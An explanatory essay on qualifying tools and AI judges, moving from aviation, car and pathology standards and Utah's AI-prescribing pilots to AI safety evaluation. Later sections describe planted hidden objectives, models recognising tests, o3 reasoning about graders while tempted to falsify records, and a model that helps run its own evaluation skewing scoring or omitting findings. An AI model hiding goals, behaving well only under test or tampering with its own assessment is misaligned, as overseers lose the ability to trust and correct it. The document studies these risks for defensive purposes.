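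Accreditation bodies assess whether a laboratory is competent by inspecting its equipment, records and staff training, and by reviewing its proficiency results. Each accreditation body is itself assessed by others, which send experts to examine its procedures and watch its inspectors at work. Under international agreements, bodies that pass recognise one another's decisions. No body has authority over the rest, and the same is true when laboratories that make their own kilograms compare them.

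Accreditation bodies that assess each other can expose a careless one if they are willing to fail it. They may be reluctant, since they depend on the same agreements and will be assessed later themselves. They have probably also learned the same methods, so they could all approve a laboratory that correctly follows a bad procedure. Even when a glucose meter has a valid certificate and a complete calibration record, inspectors still need to compare its readings with those from a better method, using blood from real patients.

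## Approving a tool for one limited use

A glucose meter that is good enough for a patient deciding what to eat may not be good enough for a hospital deciding how much insulin to give. Regulators therefore usually approve a tool for a specific context of use rather than judging whether it is trustworthy in general. They want more evidence when an undetected error could do more harm, and may want less if somebody will check the tool's output.

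### Which tools need proof in aviation

DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA published in 2011, sets out how to develop software for aircraft. Developers use many tools in this work, such as compilers, code generators and testing programs. Qualifying a tool means proving that it is fit for its job. Developers have to do this only if the tool eliminates, reduces or automates a step that DO-178C requires and nobody verifies its output.

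A compiler produces the instructions that run on the aircraft and can make errors, but developers don't normally have to qualify it, because they test the compiled program and should catch those errors. For the most critical software, they must also account for any machine code that they can't trace directly to the source.

When a tool does need qualification, the amount of proof depends partly on the software it is used for. Level A software could cause a catastrophe if it failed. The effects would be hazardous at level B, major at C and minor at D. A companion standard, DO-330, describes the work required at five tool qualification levels, where 1 is the strictest:

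| What the tool could do | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert an error, because its output becomes part of the aircraft's software | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Miss an error, when its results also justify skipping other checks or development steps | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Only miss an error | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A code generator for level A software must be developed about as carefully as the software itself. For a tool that could only miss an error, users mainly have to show that it does what they need in their own setup. The difference is reasonable, because a checking tool does harm only when the software it checks contains an error and the tool misses it. If one module in 100 contains a dangerous error and the tool misses one error in ten, only one module in 1,000 gets through with a dangerous error.

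The middle row covers tools that replace more than one safeguard. Suppose a program checks that code never divides by zero. If developers use it only to replace a manual search for such errors, it belongs in the bottom row. If they also use its results to justify skipping some tests, it moves to the middle row, because one mistake by the tool could let through an error that either the manual search or the tests might have caught.

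The qualification applies to a particular project, so developers may have to do more work to use the tool on another aircraft. They also have to be clear about which outputs people verify. If people reviewed every transcript that an AI judge flagged but none that it passed, they could find its false positives but not its false negatives.

### How cars differ

ISO 26262, the main standard for the safety of electronic systems in cars, has developers consider whether a fault in the tool could introduce an error or let one go undetected. If it couldn't, they don't have to qualify the tool. If it could, they estimate how likely they are to prevent or catch the error. If they have high confidence that they would, they don't have to qualify the tool either. Medium confidence puts the tool at level 2, and anything lower puts it at level 3.

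The evidence they need also depends on how dangerous a failure of the car's system would be. When a failure would be less dangerous, the standard favours a good record of previous use or an assessment of how the tool's maker developed it. When it would be most dangerous, the standard favours testing the tool directly or showing that its maker followed a safety standard.

Unlike the aviation rules, ISO 26262 treats a tool that inserts an error the same as one that misses an error. It also gives partial credit for checks that catch only some errors, which is more realistic than asking only whether somebody verifies the output. But developers themselves estimate how well their checks work, so they can avoid work by being too optimistic. For example, if they use one tool to generate both a program and its tests, both may contain the same mistake about the design. The tests would then pass, even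 though the developers were counting on them to catch the tool's errors.

### A tool for reading liver biopsies

Medicines regulators have used this approach for AIM-NASH, an AI tool that helps in trials of drugs for MASH. In this disease, formerly called NASH, fat builds up in the liver and causes inflammation and scarring. Drug companies take small samples of patients' livers to decide who can join a trial and whether the drug worked. Pathologists score each sample for fat, scarring and two signs of inflammation, but they often disagree.

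The tool's developer, PathAI, first met US regulators about it in January 2020. The European Medicines Agency's *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025) accepted the tool five years later. FDA (2025) followed in December, calling it the first AI drug development tool it had qualified.

European regulators allow the tool as an aid to a single central pathologist in phase 2 and phase 3 trials, the later stages of testing a drug. Laboratories must scan the slides with one scanner model, the Aperio AT2. At the time of the US decision, Fierce Biotech reported that the FDA had not cleared the tool for diagnosing patients outside trials.

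PathAI's own tests show why the scanner matters. When it ran the tool five times on the same image, the scores were identical. When a laboratory scanned the same slides on three different days, 93 to 96 percent of the scores agreed, depending on the feature. When three sites scanned them on different machines of the same model, agreement fell to between 85 and 91 percent. A different model of scanner could make the scores vary more.

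PathAI used panels of liver pathologists as its reference, though pathologists are themselves fallible. Two experts scored each slide, and if they disagreed, a third broke the tie without knowing about the disagreement. The main study used 1,501 biopsies from three drug trials. At least three pathologists from a group of eight scored each biopsy unaided, and one from a group of six scored it with the tool's help. PathAI then compared both sets of scores with the panel's.

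It measured agreement with a statistic called weighted kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The weighting gives partial credit for near misses, so on a scale from 0 to 3, a score one point off gets two-thirds of the credit. If two readers' average credit was 0.80 and chance alone would give 0.50, their kappa would be 0.60.

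PathAI had to show that pathologists using the tool were not much worse than those working alone. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference in kappa had to stay above −0.1. It did for all four features:

| Feature | With AIM-NASH | Pathologists alone | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fat | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.00 (−0.03 to 0.04) |
| Inflammation within the liver tissue | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.12 (0.07 to 0.17) |
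| Swollen liver cells | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.15 (0.10 to 0.19) |
| Scarring | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.01 (−0.03 to 0.04) |

The tool clearly helped with the two features that pathologists find hardest. But in trials, one pathologist using AIM-NASH would replace a panel, so the European Medicines Agency noted that beating individual pathologists was not the most relevant test. In an earlier study of 100 patients, the agreement between two expert panels, measured by kappa, was 0.46 for inflammation, 0.51 for swollen cells, 0.71 for scarring and 0.83 for fat. By that standard, AIM-NASH does well on the two difficult features and less well on the others, although the studies used different slides. PathAI also combined the individual pathologists' scores into a makeshift second panel. The tool did slightly worse than that panel but stayed within the margin, and the regulators accepted this.

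The reference was also not entirely independent of the tool. PathAI had trained AIM-NASH's scoring on the judgments of ten pathologists from its own network, and it chose the panel experts partly because of earlier work they had done for the company. If the two groups had similar scoring habits, the tool would agree with the panel more often without being any more accurate.

The evidence was weakest for mild disease, because fewer than 1 percent of the biopsies had no scarring. The confidence interval for separating the two mildest stages of scarring from the rest went down to −0.13, outside the margin. Pathologists using the tool were better at recognising patients in the middle stages, whom these trials often recruit, but worse at excluding everyone else. A company using AIM-NASH might therefore enrol some patients who didn't meet its criteria.

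### What the pathologist can catch

The FDA says pathologists remain fully responsible for the final interpretation. They check that the sample is usable, look for signs of other diseases, and accept or reject each score. But under the procedure PathAI proposed in Europe, they accept a score if it is within one point of their own judgment. If it differs by two or more points, they send the slide to a second pathologist. If the two pathologists can't agree, the first pathologist's score stands.

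In the main study, pathologists differed from the tool by one point in 15 to 22 percent of cases, depending on the feature, and by two points in less than 2 percent, so they accepted most of its scores. Without any pathologist, the tool's kappas were 0.68, 0.42, 0.56 and 0.64, almost the same as in the table. On average, the pathologists' review made the scores hardly any more accurate.

A one-point error can matter a great deal, because these trials often aim for a one-stage improvement in scarring. The review protects against unsuitable slides and gross mistakes, but it misses most one-point errors. The argument for AIM-NASH therefore depends mainly on the tool's own accuracy. PathAI had tested that on another 607 biopsies, without pathologists reviewing the scores, and the tool met the same margin on all four features. It only just met the margin for fat, where the interval went down to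 −0.095.

Pathologists who used the tool also agreed with one another almost perfectly. On the 79 slides that several of them scored, their kappas ranged from 0.91 to 1, while those of unaided pathologists ranged from slightly below 0 to 0.74. This agreement makes a trial more consistent, but it happens largely because everyone accepts the same suggestion, so if the tool is wrong by one point, they will usually all make the same error.

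The regulators had one check on whether such errors would favour a drug. PathAI used the tool to rescore biopsies from several completed trials. In one, a drug's effect became statistically significant, while in others the response rates fell. The European Medicines Agency found this reassuring because the changes went in both directions. That is some evidence against a consistent bias, but a few trials can't rule one out for a new type of drug.

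### Loosening the checks in stages

AIM-NASH passed its main tests before any regulator accepted it. Utah is instead trying staged admission with an AI system from Nolla Health. The system began prescribing acne treatments on 5 October 2026.

Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages of review. Doctors approve every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes to a pharmacy. From then until the 500th patient, they review prescriptions after the AI has issued them. After that, they check a weekly sample. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* differs slightly, reporting that Zaid Fadul, Nolla's chief medical adviser, said the second stage would cover roughly the next 500 patients.

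In the opening stage, a bad prescription reaches a patient only if the doctor misses it too. By the middle stage, the patient may already be using the treatment when the doctor finds the mistake. That risk is easier to accept because the pilot covers only mild to moderate acne and the AI can prescribe only treatments that go on the skin. Nolla's clinicians handle anything else. The same schedule would be much harder to defend for a drug that could be fatal at the wrong dose.

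Somebody has to look at what happened to the first 100 patients, because reaching the 100th isn't evidence that the AI is safe. Utah had already started a similar pilot with Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that after about three months nobody had told the state of a serious safety incident. The office still thought it was too early for firm conclusions, so the pilot remained in its first phase, with a licensed practitioner authorising every request.

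### What an error-free record proves

A simple calculation called the rule of three helps to show how much a clean record is worth. Suppose a tool makes serious errors in a proportion p of cases, and that one error doesn't make another more likely. The chance that it makes none in n cases is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5 percent:

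(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If doctors find no serious errors in 100 cases, they can say with 95 percent confidence that the serious error rate is below about 3 percent. If the rate were higher, the chance of finding none would have been less than 5 percent. With no serious errors in 500 cases, the upper limit falls to about 0.6 percent. The real rate may be much lower than these limits. But if it were 0.6 percent and 100,000 people used the service, 600 would get a seriously wrong prescription.

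Rare failures are likely to stay hidden. A failure that affects one patient in 1,000 has a 90 percent chance of not appearing among the first 100 patients and a 61 percent chance of not appearing among the first 500. To bring the upper limit on the serious error rate down to one in 10,000, doctors would need about 30,000 cases without a serious error.

Aircraft makers aim for catastrophic failures to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. A single aircraft would have to fly for about 340,000 years without one to support that figure, which is far more testing than makers can do. This is why aviation standards depend heavily on how people develop and check software, as well as on good test results.

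The rule also assumes that doctors notice every serious error. If they notice only half, a clean record of 100 cases puts the limit at about 6 percent instead of 3. Doctors could easily miss that many errors if they see the AI's recommendation before forming an opinion.

An overall figure can also hide a problem that affects a small group. If 1 percent of patients have a skin condition that looks like acne in photographs, the first 500 patients would include about five of them. Even if the AI treated all five correctly, its error rate for such patients could be as high as 45 percent.

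The limit holds only for future cases that resemble the ones checked. Fadul told KSL that Nolla had tested more than 10,000 cases before the launch. If none of them had contained a serious error, the limit would have been 0.03 percent, but only for patients and photographs like those in the test. Fadul also hopes to offer the service to people as young as 13, and sees promise in treating urinary tract infections and influenza. Finding no serious errors in acne cases would not establish a limit for either illness. The limit also doesn't cover people who try to trick the system. Outside testers who tried this with Doctronic's AI found possible weaknesses, although the state thought its safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

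Weekly samples are partly meant to catch such changes, but they can be slow. If doctors check 20 prescriptions a week and the AI starts making serious errors in 1 percent of cases, they have only an 18 percent chance of seeing at least one error in the first week, and only a 55 percent chance within four weeks.

### When the tool changes

An update can introduce errors that the old version never made, so the old version's record may not apply to the new one. Under ISO 26262, evidence from previous use counts only for the version that people used. The European Medicines Agency similarly approved AIM-NASH only in its "locked" state, which means that PathAI can't rely on the approval if it trains the tool further or makes other major changes.

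The agency has no procedure for amending such an approval. Instead, a drug company that used AIM-NASH in its trials must report every change to the tool, even a minor one, when it applies to sell the drug. If several major changes build up, PathAI may need to have the tool qualified again. The regulators also worried that many small changes could add up to a large one. PathAI replied that it considers each new change together with all those since its last submission. Regulators elsewhere have discussed agreeing in advance which changes a company may make and how it must test them.

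An unchanged tool can also perform worse when the conditions in which it is used change. In PathAI's tests, scores for scarring were less consistent on slides from one trial. PathAI attributed this to uneven stain quality, with many stains faded and several years old. The company plans to keep comparing the tool's scores with those of expert panels and to investigate any increase in disagreement.

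After an update, developers don't always have to start over. They can run the old and new versions on the same 500 stored cases and have experts review only those where the results differ. If none differ, the rule of three implies that the update changes fewer than about 0.6 percent of results, as long as future cases are similar. When PathAI moved AIM-NASH to the software that pathologists would use, it compared results on only 20 sets of slides and found them equivalent. With a sample that small, up to about 14 percent of results could have changed without the comparison showing it. Twenty may be enough for an identical model in a new program, since a mistake in the move would probably affect most slides. But a retrained model might differ only on unusual slides, and a sample of 20 could easily contain none of them.

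## Checking AI judges against human labels and planted faults

PathAI compared AIM-NASH with panels of pathologists before regulators accepted it. People who build AI judges can similarly ask experts to label some transcripts and check whether the judge's verdicts match theirs. Some kinds of misbehaviour are so rare that the experts have no examples to label, so researchers can deliberately train a fault into a model and see whether the judge detects it.

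### Agreement between experts, then with the judge

*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes how Forum AI builds judges that assess AI models' answers to questions about the news. Senior experts explain how they evaluate such answers, and Forum AI turns their reasoning into written standards. Forum AI tests each judge in two ways before trusting it.

It starts by asking two other experts to apply the standards separately to the same answers. If they can't do this consistently, there is no clear answer key for the judge to match. Forum AI measures their agreement with a statistic called Krippendorff's alpha:

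α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

If the experts disagree on 10 percent of answers and chance alone would make them disagree on 50 percent, α is 0.8. Forum AI requires at least 0.67. If α is lower, senior experts look for ambiguous standards and revise them.

The judge then labels the same answers, and Forum AI compares its labels with the experts' final ones. It uses a score called F1, which combines precision (the share of the judge's flags that are right) with recall (the share of real cases that it flags):

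F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The target is an F1 above 0.70. The results were:

| What the judge decides | Agreement between experts (α) | Judge's F1 | Items judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of source cited | 0.83 | 0.81 | 146 |
| Whether a state controls the source | 0.69 | 0.97 | 147 |
| Whether an answer is neutral | 0.72 | 0.86 | 159 |
| Which way an answer leans politically | 0.65 | 0.79 | 99 |

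The experts narrowly failed the agreement test on political lean, so the judge's score there doesn't mean much yet. Agreement on state control is also uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from 0.52 to 0.83.

Forum AI sensibly fixed the standards before tuning its judge, so that nobody could redefine a correct answer to suit it, and tested the judge on items held out from tuning. It also compared the judge with one that the coding agent Claude Code built without the experts' standards. Claude Code's judge identified bad sources hardly better than chance, with a kappa of 0.03, compared with 0.79 for Forum AI's. But it had no information about which sources the experts considered bad, so a low score was likely.

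An F1 of 0.70 is too weak a requirement for a safety judge. A judge with 97 percent precision and 55 percent recall would pass, even though it misses 45 of every 100 real cases.

F1 also depends on how common the behaviour is in the test set. Suppose a judge catches 75 percent of the transcripts that contain the behaviour and wrongly flags 5 percent of those that don't. Its F1 is 0.83 if 500 of 1,000 transcripts contain the behaviour, but 0.36 if only 20 do. Forum AI adds extra examples of rare categories to its test sets, which helps measure how the judge handles them, but the resulting F1 may not hold in ordinary use.

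The F1 scores in the table can also hide failures because they are averages that give more weight to common categories. If states control 10 percent of the sources, a judge that never flags any of them gets a weighted F1 of 0.85, even though it is useless and shouldn't pass. Forum AI's judge is much better, and still scores 0.95 when both categories count equally.

Safety assessors would do better to set separate limits for missed cases and false alarms, and to report how many examples each figure is based on. Zhu and Chang (2026) do this for a fault detector in *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh*. The detector raised no false alarms on 20 fault-free components, and they report this as a false-alarm rate of up to 13.9 percent rather than zero.

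Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that another panel of equally qualified experts might have produced different labels. A judge that is more accurate than the labels it is checked against will seem to make mistakes, as happens with laboratory tests. Latent class methods can help if people and the judge err independently.

### Correcting the judge with a small human sample

Assessors can still use a judge that makes mistakes if they measure the mistakes and correct for them. Prediction-powered inference combines the judge's verdicts on every transcript with human labels on a small random sample:

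estimate = judge's rate overall + (human rate − judge's rate) on the sample

Suppose a judge flags 3.2 percent of 100,000 transcripts. People label 500 of them at random and find misbehaviour in 20, or 4.0 percent. The judge flagged 14 of the same 500, or 2.8 percent. The corrected estimate is:

3.2 + (4.0 − 2.8) = 4.4 percent

This is higher than the 4.0 percent that people found. The judge flagged a smaller share of transcripts in the sample than overall, which suggests that misbehaviour was slightly less common in the sample.

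The standard error of the estimate is:

√(variance of judge's verdicts ÷ N + variance of (human − judge) ÷ n)

N is the number of transcripts the judge read and n is the number that people labelled. If misbehaviour counts as 1 and its absence as 0, the human label minus the judge's label is 1 for a missed case, −1 for a false alarm and 0 when they agree.

Suppose the judge missed 10 of the 20 bad transcripts in the sample and raised four false alarms. The two variances are then about 0.031 and 0.028, which gives a standard error of about 0.75 percentage points. The 95 percent interval extends roughly two standard errors either way, from 2.9 to 5.9 percent.

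Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the 500 labelled transcripts. The human labels alone would give an estimate of 4.0 percent, plus or minus 1.7 points. Adding 100,000 verdicts from the judge narrows the margin only to 1.5 points, about as much as another 185 human labels would. If the judge had missed six cases and raised no false alarms, the margin would have been 1.0 points. When a behaviour is rare, a judge that disagrees with people more often than the behaviour occurs will usually make the estimate less certain, unless statisticians give its verdicts less weight.

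The method is unreliable when the behaviour is very rare. If it occurs in one transcript in 10,000, a random sample of 500 has a 95 percent chance of containing none. Suppose the judge flags 100 of the 100,000 transcripts, and neither the judge nor the people find anything in the sample. The estimate stays at 0.1 percent, and the formula gives a margin of only 0.02 points, because it assumes that a judge with no errors in the sample makes none elsewhere. But by the rule of three, the judge could be missing misbehaviour in up to 0.6 percent of transcripts, or 600 of them.

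People can remove the false alarms by reading all 100 flagged transcripts, but any missed cases are among the other 99,900. If one transcript in 10,000 contains a case, people would have to read all 100,000 to expect to find ten.

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, put four models in a simulated AI company to see whether they would sabotage safety research (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*). An AI judge flagged some transcripts for sabotage, but people reviewed a subset of these and found only false alarms. With no confirmed sabotage, the researchers had no real cases for tuning the judge. They relied on human review instead, but reviewing flagged transcripts can't reveal sabotage the judge missed.

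### Searching for a fault that somebody planted

Planting a fault gives evaluators a known answer to check an AI judge against. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) uses planted faults because researchers often don't know the truth about naturally arising misalignment and can't easily control for its possible causes.

In an auditing game, one group trains a hidden objective into a model and others try to discover it. Marks and colleagues ran the best-known game in 2025. They trained their model with a reward model, a program that scores answers during training, and the model could exploit flaws in that program (*Spilling the Beans*, 2025). They also analysed eight auditing techniques (*Agents of Chaos*, 2026). Three of the four human teams discovered the objective (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026).

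This showed that such an audit can work, but four teams are too few to establish a detection rate. With three successes in four, the true rate could be anywhere from about 19 to 99 percent. All four teams also looked for the same objective, and none could repeat the audit once they knew the answer.

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent so that they could repeat the game many times. They trained versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 model to each show one of 14 behaviours, including flattery, made-up citations and a secret preference for Russia's interests. They made four versions for each behaviour, using different training methods, which gave 56 models. They also trained the models not to confess.

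The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and succeeded if any of them was right:

| Tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, with a version of the model altered to be more honest | 22.3% |
| Chat, with reports from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Chat, with a second AI model that writes the openings of the target's answers | 51.6% |
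| Chat, with a second AI model that gets the target to write as the user | 53.2% |
| Chat, with a second AI model that gives the target plain text to continue | 58.0% |

Even the best tools missed the behaviour in 42 percent of runs. On the hardest group of models, the average success rate was 22.2 percent, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

Some tools misled the agent. The altered models often claimed to have misalignment they didn't have, so the agent investigated false leads. In other cases, the agent had the right evidence but misunderstood it. Petri's reports directly described one model becoming more and more enthusiastic during a conversation, but the agent mistook this for flattery.

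The scoring was generous, because the agent could be wrong nine times out of ten and still succeed. An AI classifier decided whether a guess matched, and that classifier also needs checking. Every model had a planted behaviour, so the success rates don't measure how often the agent would report one in a model without any. However, Haiku is Anthropic's smallest line of models, and a more capable agent would probably find more.

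These rates limit how reassuring a clean audit can be. Suppose an assessor thinks there is an 80 percent chance that a model has no hidden fault, and uses an audit that never reports a fault where there is none. A clean result raises that probability to 90 percent if the audit detects 58 percent of hidden faults, but only to 84 percent if it detects 22 percent.

### Do planted faults resemble natural ones?

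An audit's detection rate on planted faults applies to natural faults only if both kinds are about equally hard to find. Sheshadri and colleagues think their planted faults may be easier to find, because training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small part of the model in ways that researchers can often interpret. Natural misalignment might be spread more widely through the model.

Planting a fault can also damage the model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined models that other researchers had built for this purpose. In one set, researchers had trained a model to follow a hidden rule when deciding whether to buy a car. Its training consisted only of "yes" or "no" answers, so it gave no explanation when asked for its reasons. An auditor might miss the rule simply because the model could no longer hold a normal conversation.

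Wang and colleagues retrained 80 models in this set with a gentler method that compares good and bad answers. This restored much of their ability to chat and reason normally. Where those abilities recovered most, one tool for reading a model's internal activity also became better at finding the rule. In another set of 19, the tool also worked better on models that had stayed closer to the original. Some planted faults therefore make a tool look worse than it would on a healthy model. But training a model on invented documents often left obvious traces in its internal activity, which could make other tools look better.

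Whether an audit detects a fault may depend less on the fault's size than on how often the model uses the faulty part. Zhu and Chang planted faults in a simulated decision-making program. As the share of the program's normal activity that passed through the altered part rose from 15 to 95 percent, they went from detecting none of the 54 faults to detecting all of them. This share predicted detection better than the alteration's size did. Their program was much simpler than an AI model, but the same reasoning suggests that an audit's success at catching constant flattery is weak evidence that it would catch sabotage that happens once in 10,000 tasks.

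Researchers can plant only faults they have thought of, so a tool that finds planted faults may still miss natural ones. Detection rates are therefore most useful for comparing tools and for rejecting those that can't find even easy faults. It also makes sense to plant several kinds of fault by several methods, as Sheshadri and colleagues did.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

Assessors often use several AI judges, which helps only if the judges make different mistakes.

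*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong answers. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even from different companies. A Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer to 99.9 percent of the questions both got wrong, although nobody had publicly said they were related.

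Kim and colleagues then used some of the best models to judge the others. A judge marked a wrong answer as right if it would have made the same mistake, so it overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from its own company. It also understated the accuracy of stronger models, because it rejected correct answers to questions it would have got wrong. These results show that choosing judges from different companies doesn't make them independent, but they don't directly show how often safety judges fail together, because grading exam answers is different from spotting misbehaviour.

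If N judges are equally accurate and every pair has an error correlation of ρ, the panel is worth roughly this many independent judges:

N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same model, so ten copies are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. In a simulated market, ten agents running on one model were right 67.6 percent of the time, compared with 70.2 percent for a single agent.

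Using different developers' models may not help much either. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. By the formula, the three would be worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. That estimate is probably too low, because if all three give an event a 70 percent chance and it doesn't happen, they all have the same error, even if 70 percent was the best possible forecast.

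*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) makes the related objection that the amount of excess agreement depends on what researchers compare it with. Two models may both succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones without having influenced each other, so their agreement may come from the questions rather than from shared training data. The cause matters less to someone relying on a panel of judges, because the panel fails whenever a transcript is so hard to interpret that every judge misses the problem. Knight and Leveson's students also failed together on difficult cases without copying one another.

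### Claude models as judges of Claude

Critics feared shared mistakes of this kind because most of Claude Opus 4.8's evaluators were Claude models too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model describes the main audit, in which Claude Mythos Preview and a version of Opus 4.7 without its usual safeguards each tested it in about 1,300 scenarios and scored its behaviour. Opus 4.7 also summarised several hundred thousand transcripts from the new model's training and graded how well the new model followed Anthropic's written principles.

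Anthropic tested whether Claude models favour Claude when they score transcripts. It gave them transcripts written by a smaller Claude model, told them that the author was either Claude or another company's AI, and compared the scores. Opus 4.8 showed no measurable preference, but Opus 4.7 favoured Claude by up to 0.4 points on a ten-point scale.

The good result for Opus 4.8 doesn't answer the criticism, because Opus 4.7 did much of the judging. Opus 4.7's bias was small and unlikely to explain large differences in scores. But the experiment changed only the author's name on the transcript, so it couldn't show whether the judge would miss faults it shared with the model it was judging. A judge that missed those faults would give the same score under either name.

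Other parts of the assessment were more independent. Experts at Anthropic spent over 100 hours on the investigation and read hundreds or thousands of transcripts themselves. UK AISI ran its own sabotage tests and found no case in which Opus 4.8 compromised safety research unprompted. AISI and the nonprofit Meridian Labs also ran a smaller audit with Petri, using judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Opus 4.8 appeared to be the best-behaved publicly available model on nearly every measure. But Anthropic published only the average of the three judges' scores, so readers can't tell whether the two outside judges agreed with Claude.

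The criticism is therefore fair for the main audit but weaker for the assessment as a whole. It also affects some conclusions more than others. If the judges were equally lenient towards Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, the comparison between them would still be valid, although both scores would be too favourable. Kim and colleagues recommend measuring a judge's errors separately for each model it grades. Anthropic could do this by having people label random samples of transcripts from Claude and its competitors, then reporting how often each judge missed a problem in each group.

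### Models that recognise a test

All these methods depend on the model behaving in tests as it would in real use. If it behaves well only when it recognises a test, prediction-powered inference will accurately estimate how often it misbehaves in tests, but not in real use. An audit that finds planted faults the model shows openly could still miss a behaviour it hides during tests. A judge could also recognise a test of its own bias and grade more fairly than usual.

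Recent models are fairly good at spotting tests. AISI gave Opus 4.8 real transcripts and synthetic reproductions of the same tasks, and the model told them apart with 79 percent accuracy, up from 68 percent for Opus 4.7. Souly and colleagues had found that the best earlier model reached only 62 percent in a similar experiment. In one set of sabotage tests, Opus 4.8 said without prompting in 26.3 percent of cases that it might be in a test.

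Recognising a test doesn't always change what a model does. When Anthropic suppressed Opus 4.8's internal signs of this awareness, the model's behaviour changed only modestly. But asking a model whether it can spot a test works only if the model answers honestly, and Anthropic acknowledges that a malicious model could easily pretend it can't.

*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (OpenAI, 2026) traces how this kind of reasoning developed in the o3 model. During training meant only to make o3 more capable, the share of alignment test cases in which it mentioned being tested rose from 2 to 20.6 percent. In one test that gave the model a reason to falsify records, it reasoned about graders or monitors 54.9 percent of the time late in that training, but only 2.7 percent by release. Its rate of misbehaviour fell from 95.2 to 0.7 percent. OpenAI couldn't tell whether the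 model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had just stopped writing down its thoughts about being graded.

*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes a method for making tests more realistic by repeatedly criticising and rewriting the AI auditor's planned actions. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the target, this raised the tests' win rate in realism comparisons from 10 to 26 percent. Tests that were indistinguishable from real use would presumably win about 50 percent of the time.

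*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) has an AI auditor continue a real coding session rather than invent the whole situation, because invention introduces many of the clues that reveal a test. Anthropic did something similar with real sessions from its own staff, and Opus 4.8 was less able to distinguish those tests from ordinary work.

Realistic details can't disguise a task that is suspicious in itself. Companies may never ask a model to do some of the dangerous jobs that matter most for safety, so a request to do one is good evidence of a test. Souly and colleagues point out that the result needn't be misleading if the model would be equally likely to treat the same request as a test in real use.

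## Using a new AI model in its own safety assessment

Besides using AI models to judge transcripts, developers let a new model repair the software that tests it when time is short, and they ask closely related models to review what they have written about the new model. Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's own documents, so readers can infer little from the number of problems in them about whether other developers have fewer.

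### Claude Opus 4.6 and its own test software

Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.6 had helped debug its own evaluation software and analyse the results. It also described the risk that a misaligned model could use this role to influence the tools meant to measure it.

Even a routine decision about how to score crashed runs can change a result. Suppose a model attempts 200 tasks in a test of dangerous abilities and solves 96, but 40 of the runs crash. If the testers count the crashed runs as failures, the model scores 48 percent. If they drop them, it scores 60 percent. Both choices are defensible, so a model could make itself look less dangerous by recommending that crashed runs count as failures.

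People can check most of the new model's repairs to a test by reading every change to the program and by running an older model through the test before and after the change to see whether its score moves. An analysis of the results is harder to check, because an analyst can mislead people by leaving something out, and people might have to go through the results themselves to notice. They are less likely to do that when they are in a hurry, which is also when they most want the model's help.

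Anthropic's defence seemed circular because one of its reasons, that it had found no dangerous goals in Opus 4.6, came from the assessment the model had helped to run. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on the model, which followed soon after its release, gives a fuller defence with three main claims:

1. Models trained by Anthropic's current methods are unlikely to have dangerous, coherent misaligned goals.
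2. The alignment assessment found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6.
3. Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be capable of hiding such goals from that assessment.

Anthropic doesn't think any of these is enough by itself. The claim about its training methods depends largely on experience with Opus 4.5, a similar model that people had used widely without seeing signs of such goals. Opus 4.6 couldn't have tampered with that evidence. But Anthropic also used AI judgments to support its view that its training didn't encourage models to seek power. It had Opus 4.5 rate each training environment from 0 (no concern) to 100. No rating was above 18, although the grader failed to run on a small minority of environments.

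Anthropic also warned that it couldn't use this argument for every future model, because the argument works only when a similar and not much weaker model has already been in use without warning signs. The answer to the circularity objection therefore depends mostly on the claim that Opus 4.6 couldn't hide its goals. If that is true, the assessment's finding has some value even though the model helped produce it.

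### Twenty-four hours before internal use

Companies usually use a new model internally before releasing it, which gives the model access to their code and computers. Anthropic used to let its staff use a new model as soon as tests during training suggested that a version was ready. Claude Mythos Preview was so much more capable than earlier models that Anthropic added a 24-hour review before allowing wider internal use. During the review, only a small group of testers could use the model, and Anthropic kept it out of internal tools such as Claude Code, where it could have acted on its own.

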